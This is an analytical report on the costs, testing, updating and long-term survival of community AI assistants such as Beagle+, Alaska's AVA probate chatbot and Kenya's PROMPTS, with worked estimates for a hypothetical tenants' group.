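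Lawyers at People's Law School read every conversation in Beagle+'s first year. The school's *Beagle+ fetches access to justice* (2025) reports that they flagged 1% as needing improvement. They fixed about half of those by changing the legal content and the rest by changing the chatbot's instructions, for example by telling it to ask which level of court was involved when that wasn't clear.

Finding one fault would have taken five hours of reading at three minutes per conversation. Beagle+ had handled more than 15,000 conversations by January 2026. According to Citizen Portal, an AI judge now scores them and flags the ones a person should read. This makes the work manageable, though AI judges often miss what an answer leaves out.

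A model change can improve an assistant and introduce a dangerous error at the same time. In one comparison that People's Law School published, the team switched from GPT-4 to GPT-4-turbo and kept the same instructions. The number of "very valuable" answers rose from 10 to 25 out of 42, and the number that the lawyers rated "unsafe" fell from two to zero. But the number of "very unsafe" answers rose from zero to one. A group that looked only at the average would have seen an improvement and missed that answer.

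### AVA, Alaska's probate chatbot

The Alaska Court System built AVA, the Alaska Virtual Assistant, for people dealing with probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property. Its costs are unusually well documented. The National Center for State Courts provided a grant, and the legal technology company LawDroid developed the chatbot.

NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (2026) reports that the team building the chatbot, AVA, planned to finish in three months but took more than 15. Early versions used information from outside the court's documents. When the team asked where to get legal help, AVA suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school, but Alaska has no law school. The team also removed AVA's condolences after test users complained that it kept saying it was sorry for their loss.

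The team wrote 91 test questions but cut the set to 16 because running them and reviewing the answers took too long. At three minutes per answer, all 91 would take only about four and a half hours, so the reviewers presumably needed much longer per answer or had to repeat the test many times. If a lawyer needs 15 minutes to check an answer properly, the tenants' group's 300 test answers would take 75 hours, compared with 15 hours at three minutes each.

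A shorter test also misses more. Suppose a new model spoils one answer in 20. The chance that a random set of $n$ questions includes at least one spoiled answer is

$$1-0.95^n$$

This is 99% for 91 questions but only 56% for 16. AVA's team chose its 16 from common questions, complicated ones and ones that AVA had got wrong before, so they should catch more failures than a random 16 would. But a new model can also fail on questions that the old one answered well.

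The queries cost almost nothing. Tom Martin, who runs LawDroid, told NBC News that 20 queries would cost about 11 cents in one setup. At that price, 1,000 queries would cost $5.50, which would pay for about eight minutes of staff time at $40 an hour. Martin expects to keep checking AVA as companies retire old models and release new ones.

Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, called the work "so very labor-intensive". The court had hoped AVA could do what its self-help center staff do, but Marz was no longer confident that chatbots could. Models have improved considerably since most of this testing, so a court that started now would probably see fewer fabrications, such as law schools that don't exist, but it would still need people to check the answers.

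The Alaska Court System released AVA in January 2026, according to *February 17th, 2026, Court Leader's Advantage Podcast Episode* (2026), and its website still offered the chatbot in May. The court's page *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* tells users to check each answer against the linked court pages. It also says that the court keeps transcripts and may ask outside organizations to audit the answers and publish a report. Such a report would help other courts judge whether the extra year was worthwhile.

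### Two years in a university course

Few teams report how an assistant performs after its first months. *Towards Reliable Agents* (Wang, Harjono and Lawrence, 2025) describes one that answered students' questions in a computer science course at the University of British Columbia in 2023 and again in 2024. Teaching assistants rated its answers.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 75 | 451 |
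| Helpful answers, leaving out unanswerable questions | 53.2% | 66.9% |
| Harmful or wrong | 10.1% | 6.2% |
| Needed more material in the documents | 72.2% | 86.3% |

The answers became more helpful after the team rewrote its instructions, although the team also changed the base model between the two years. The fall in harmful or wrong answers is less certain, because the first year had so few questions that chance could explain it.

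The shortage of documents did not improve. Wang and colleagues conclude that with a small corpus, the main obstacle is missing material, and search refinements such as reranking help little. The course had less at stake than an eviction, but the finding is another reason for a small group to write missing pages before adjusting the search software.

In 2024 the team also saved earlier answers and reused them when a new question was at least 95% similar to an old one. This answered about a fifth of the questions. A housing assistant would have to use this shortcut carefully, because "How long do I have to respond to a notice?" and "How long do I have to respond to a summons?" score as very similar but need different answers. The group would also have to delete the saved answers whenever the law changed, or the assistant would keep giving the old deadline after someone had corrected the page.

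### What automatic updating gives up

Software can do some of the updating. Cyberjustice Laboratory contrasts Beagle+, whose software refreshes its content every night, with AVA, whose team turned the court's material into question-and-answer pairs and had each pair vetted. AVA's method takes more staff time. Beagle+'s content comes from the school's own websites, where lawyers have already reviewed it, so the nightly update skips only the check on how a new page changes the chatbot's answers.

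Keeping an assistant up to date is harder for news organizations because a story can be accurate on the day it appears and misleading a month later. The Texas Tribune's *Running Out*, a special report on the state's water shortage, includes a chatbot that answers only from the Tribune's own stories, which editors have checked. The Tribune adds every new story it writes about water. In 2025 it first reported that Texans would vote on a $20 billion water package and then, in November, that they had approved it. A chatbot with both stories might still describe the vote as coming up.

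Developers can reduce this risk by labelling stories with dates and ranking recent ones higher. This works well for news, where the latest story usually replaces earlier ones. But in law, a recent page about a minor exception may outrank an older, still correct page with the main rule.

The Tribune's method for finding gaps in what its chatbot can answer is easy to copy. When the chatbot can't answer a question, it sends it to the reporters. Texas Tribune (2025) says they read every such question and published answers to the six most common. Those answers help readers who never use the chatbot, and the Tribune can also add them to it.

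For the tenants' group, the choice between automatic and manual updating depends on how often automatic updates go wrong. If staff upload the 40 changed pages once a month, each change waits about two weeks on average, so about 20 pages are out of date at any time. With automatic nightly copying, fewer than one page is out of date on average. But suppose one automatic update in 20 introduces a mistake, such as a heading attached to the wrong deadline, and nobody notices for three months. The corpus would then contain about six bad pages at any time. Automatic updating would still be better, unless more than about one update in six went wrong.

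The group could also combine the two. Its software could copy ordinary changes overnight but hold any page with a changed date, amount or phone number until someone approves it.

Copying a source also can't show that it has stopped changing because nobody maintains it. A website run by WHO, the UN health agency, carries a notice saying that updates would end on December 26, 2025, and that the pages would stay online until December 2026. An assistant that copied the pages every night would find no changes and could keep presenting them as current for a year.

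### PROMPTS and the aid cuts

Mulago Foundation's *Jacaranda Health* (2025) puts the cost of PROMPTS, the Kenyan text service, at about $2.50 per mother. That is more than three times the 74 cents in the earlier trial, perhaps because the newer figure includes more of the expenses. Kenyan counties pay 10%, or about 25 cents per mother, and philanthropy pays the rest.

Jacaranda, which runs PROMPTS, was aiming for a cost of $1.50 per mother in 2026, and Mulago expects an eventual cost of $1. If the counties kept paying 25 cents, their share would rise to 17% and then to 25%, so donors would still pay for most of the service. Mulago, which has invested $950,000 in Jacaranda, argues that governments could afford much more at those prices. Ghana's government has committed to covering some costs, such as helpdesk staff.

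Relying on donors became riskier in 2025. *Resilience in action* (2025), by the global health organization PATH, estimates that foreign aid for maternal, newborn and child health fell by 49% that year across ten African countries. Kenya lost up to half of its funding for maternal and newborn health, according to Otieno's *Kenya loses half of maternal health funding in 2025* (2026). The cuts don't seem to have stopped PROMPTS, which was still running in 2026, but they may have weakened the clinics its nurses send women to.

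The IRC, which runs ALMA and Signpost, reported that it had lost dozens of US government grants by February 28, 2025. In July 2026 it called on technology companies and philanthropists to fund its AI tools. Such funding could keep the services open, but an organization whose assistant runs on a donor's model may find it awkward to switch to a competitor's.

ALMA also shows how much the upkeep cost per person depends on the number of users. According to the IRC (2026), 800 people exchanged more than 21,000 messages with it in its first three months, while the hope at launch was to reach 100,000 people within a year. If ALMA's upkeep cost only as much as the imaginary tenants' group's, about $2,500 a month including software, those three months would have cost about $7,500, or roughly $9 per person. With 25,000 users, a quarter of the number hoped for in the first year, it would have been 30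 cents per person.

Aid cuts can also weaken an assistant's sources. The number of updates published on ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service, fell by about 20% in 2025. A refugee service could have less information to give people even if its software worked perfectly.

### How services end

The maintainer of Forced Migration Current Awareness (FMCA), a blog that pointed researchers to free material on refugees, decided in November 2025 to start winding it down. According to the blog's post *20th Anniversary of FMCA!* (2025), the task was manageable at first, but the literature grew too large and the ways of finding information changed. The blog had lasted 20 years and more than 9,100 posts, much longer than most volunteer projects can expect, but it still depended on one person's willingness to continue.

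Other services end because a funder leaves. *The aid collapse is a stress test for locally built health tech* (Karim, 2026) says of donor-funded health platforms that "When the funding stops, the platform stops." Karim co-founded a Bangladeshi health platform that presents itself as the alternative, so the argument is partly self-interested. But Osayi, in *We Lost Access to Our Own Data*, describes a health programme in northern Nigeria that couldn't reach its own records after US support ended. A tenants' group can guard against such a loss by keeping a current copy of its documents, test questions and instructions somewhere that neither its contractor nor its funder controls.

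None of these were AI assistants. Organizations tend to announce when they launch a chatbot but not when they stop updating it, so nobody knows how many community assistants have closed or become outdated.

### Four ways to share the work

Free Law Project, a US non-profit, is building the Litigant Portal, shared software for people who come to court without a lawyer. *A Summer of Site Visits* (Frank, 2026) describes work with courts in Ohio, Arizona and North Dakota. Users can click through a series of questions or ask an AI assistant that draws on the same court-provided content. A grant from Amazon Web Services lets the founding courts take part for free.

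Sharing software helps most at the start, because each court avoids building its own version of AVA, but it saves much less work afterwards. Security and software take only 4 of the 58 hours in the tenants' group's budget. Frank still had to visit the courts and go through their decision trees with local staff, because a shared program doesn't contain each court's procedures. The courts will also need another source of money if the grant ends before the work is finished.

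The Norwegian Refugee Council, an aid organization, had a similar experience with a chatbot for its own staff. Elrha's *AI-powered knowledge Chatbot (Norwegian Refugee Council)* (2025) reports that the team built a prototype in three months, using a small model on its own cloud servers, and found the running costs low and predictable. But people who knew each policy well had to check the answers, because the chatbot could cite old documents or blend two unrelated ones. The organization had not yet found money to offer the tool more widely, and hoped sharing it with partner organizations would attract donors.

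Sharing the documents, as in the "subfloor" proposed by Suresh and colleagues, would save more. Suppose ten California tenants' groups each spend 30 hours a month on revisions, or 300 hours in all, and 80% of the changes concern state law. One team could make the state changes for everyone in 24 hours, and each group would need 6 hours for its local ones, for a total of 84 hours. But a mistake in the shared pages would reach all ten groups, so they should spend some of the 216 hours they save on a second check.

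They could also pool test questions. People's Law School published its 42 test questions, but the panel that Citizen Portal summarized warned that a company might train a later model on public ones, which would make the test less reliable. Groups that trust each other could exchange questions privately.

A health department can pay for an information service every year, as it pays for clinics. MomConnect, a text service for mothers in South Africa, belongs to the national health department. According to the department's *What is MomConnect?*, almost 5 million mothers have registered since 2014, and they can use an automated chatbot or write to a helpdesk staffed by people. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes a phased handover by Reach Digital Health, the non-profit behind the service.

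Public money suits advice on pregnancy better than advice on fighting the government. A city that funds a tenants' assistant may object when the assistant helps people challenge the city's own housing agency. A group could use public money for pages that state the law and members' dues for the rest.

**Leaving the answers to general-purpose assistants.** The tenants' group could close its chatbot and keep only its web pages, which ChatGPT and other assistants could still find. It would no longer need to retest models, read conversations or secure the software, which would save 19 of its 58 hours. Tracking changes in the law and revising the pages would still take the other 39. If the group dropped the pages too, it would save those hours, but general-purpose assistants would lose a local source.

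Helping people use general-purpose assistants well takes work too. In *When courts meet GenAI*, Butler (2026) reports that Alaska's court system tried to sort AI uses for people without lawyers into traffic-light categories. The team struggled because a safe use could become risky in a slightly different case, and its examples sounded like endorsements. It decided to train clerks, librarians and self-help staff to talk about AI with the people they serve.

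Of these four options, pooling documents looks like the best value for a small group, because revising them is the group's largest cost and much of the law is the same in the next town. The same pages can also supply a narrow assistant, a general-purpose one or a volunteer on the phone, so pooling doesn't commit the group to a chatbot.

### Data on survival and cost

Better data could show whether community assistants last long enough to justify building them. AI4D's *Getting to scale* notes that few pilot projects in this field achieve lasting national adoption, and announces a study of how PROMPTS grew from three Kenyan health facilities in 2016. That study will be useful, but it can't show how often other projects fail because it covers only one success.

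Funders could require every assistant they support to report its launch date, monthly staff hours, costs, number of users and, if it closes, the reason. They would have to allow for tools that are still new. Suppose 40 assistants launch and 8 close in their first year. Of the 32 that remain, 12 have only just reached their first anniversary, so researchers can follow 20 through a second year, and 5 of those close. The estimated chance of lasting two years is

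$$\left(1-\frac{8}{40}\right)\left(1-\frac{5}{20}\right)=60\%$$

Simply counting the 27 assistants still open would give 67.5%, which is too optimistic because 12 of them haven't faced their second year.

An assistant can also stay online long after people stop maintaining it. Researchers should ask each one about a rule that changed in the past six months, and count it as surviving only if it gives the new rule.

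The most useful cost figure would be the price of each good answer beyond what a general-purpose assistant would give. If the tenants' group spends $2,520 a month to answer 1,000 questions, and its assistant's share of good answers is 10 percentage points higher than ChatGPT's, each extra good answer costs about $25. If the advantage is only 2 points, each costs $126, and the group might do better to spend the money on its phone line. Whether the assistant is worth the money also depends on which questions it answers better, since $126 is a low price for preventing an eviction.
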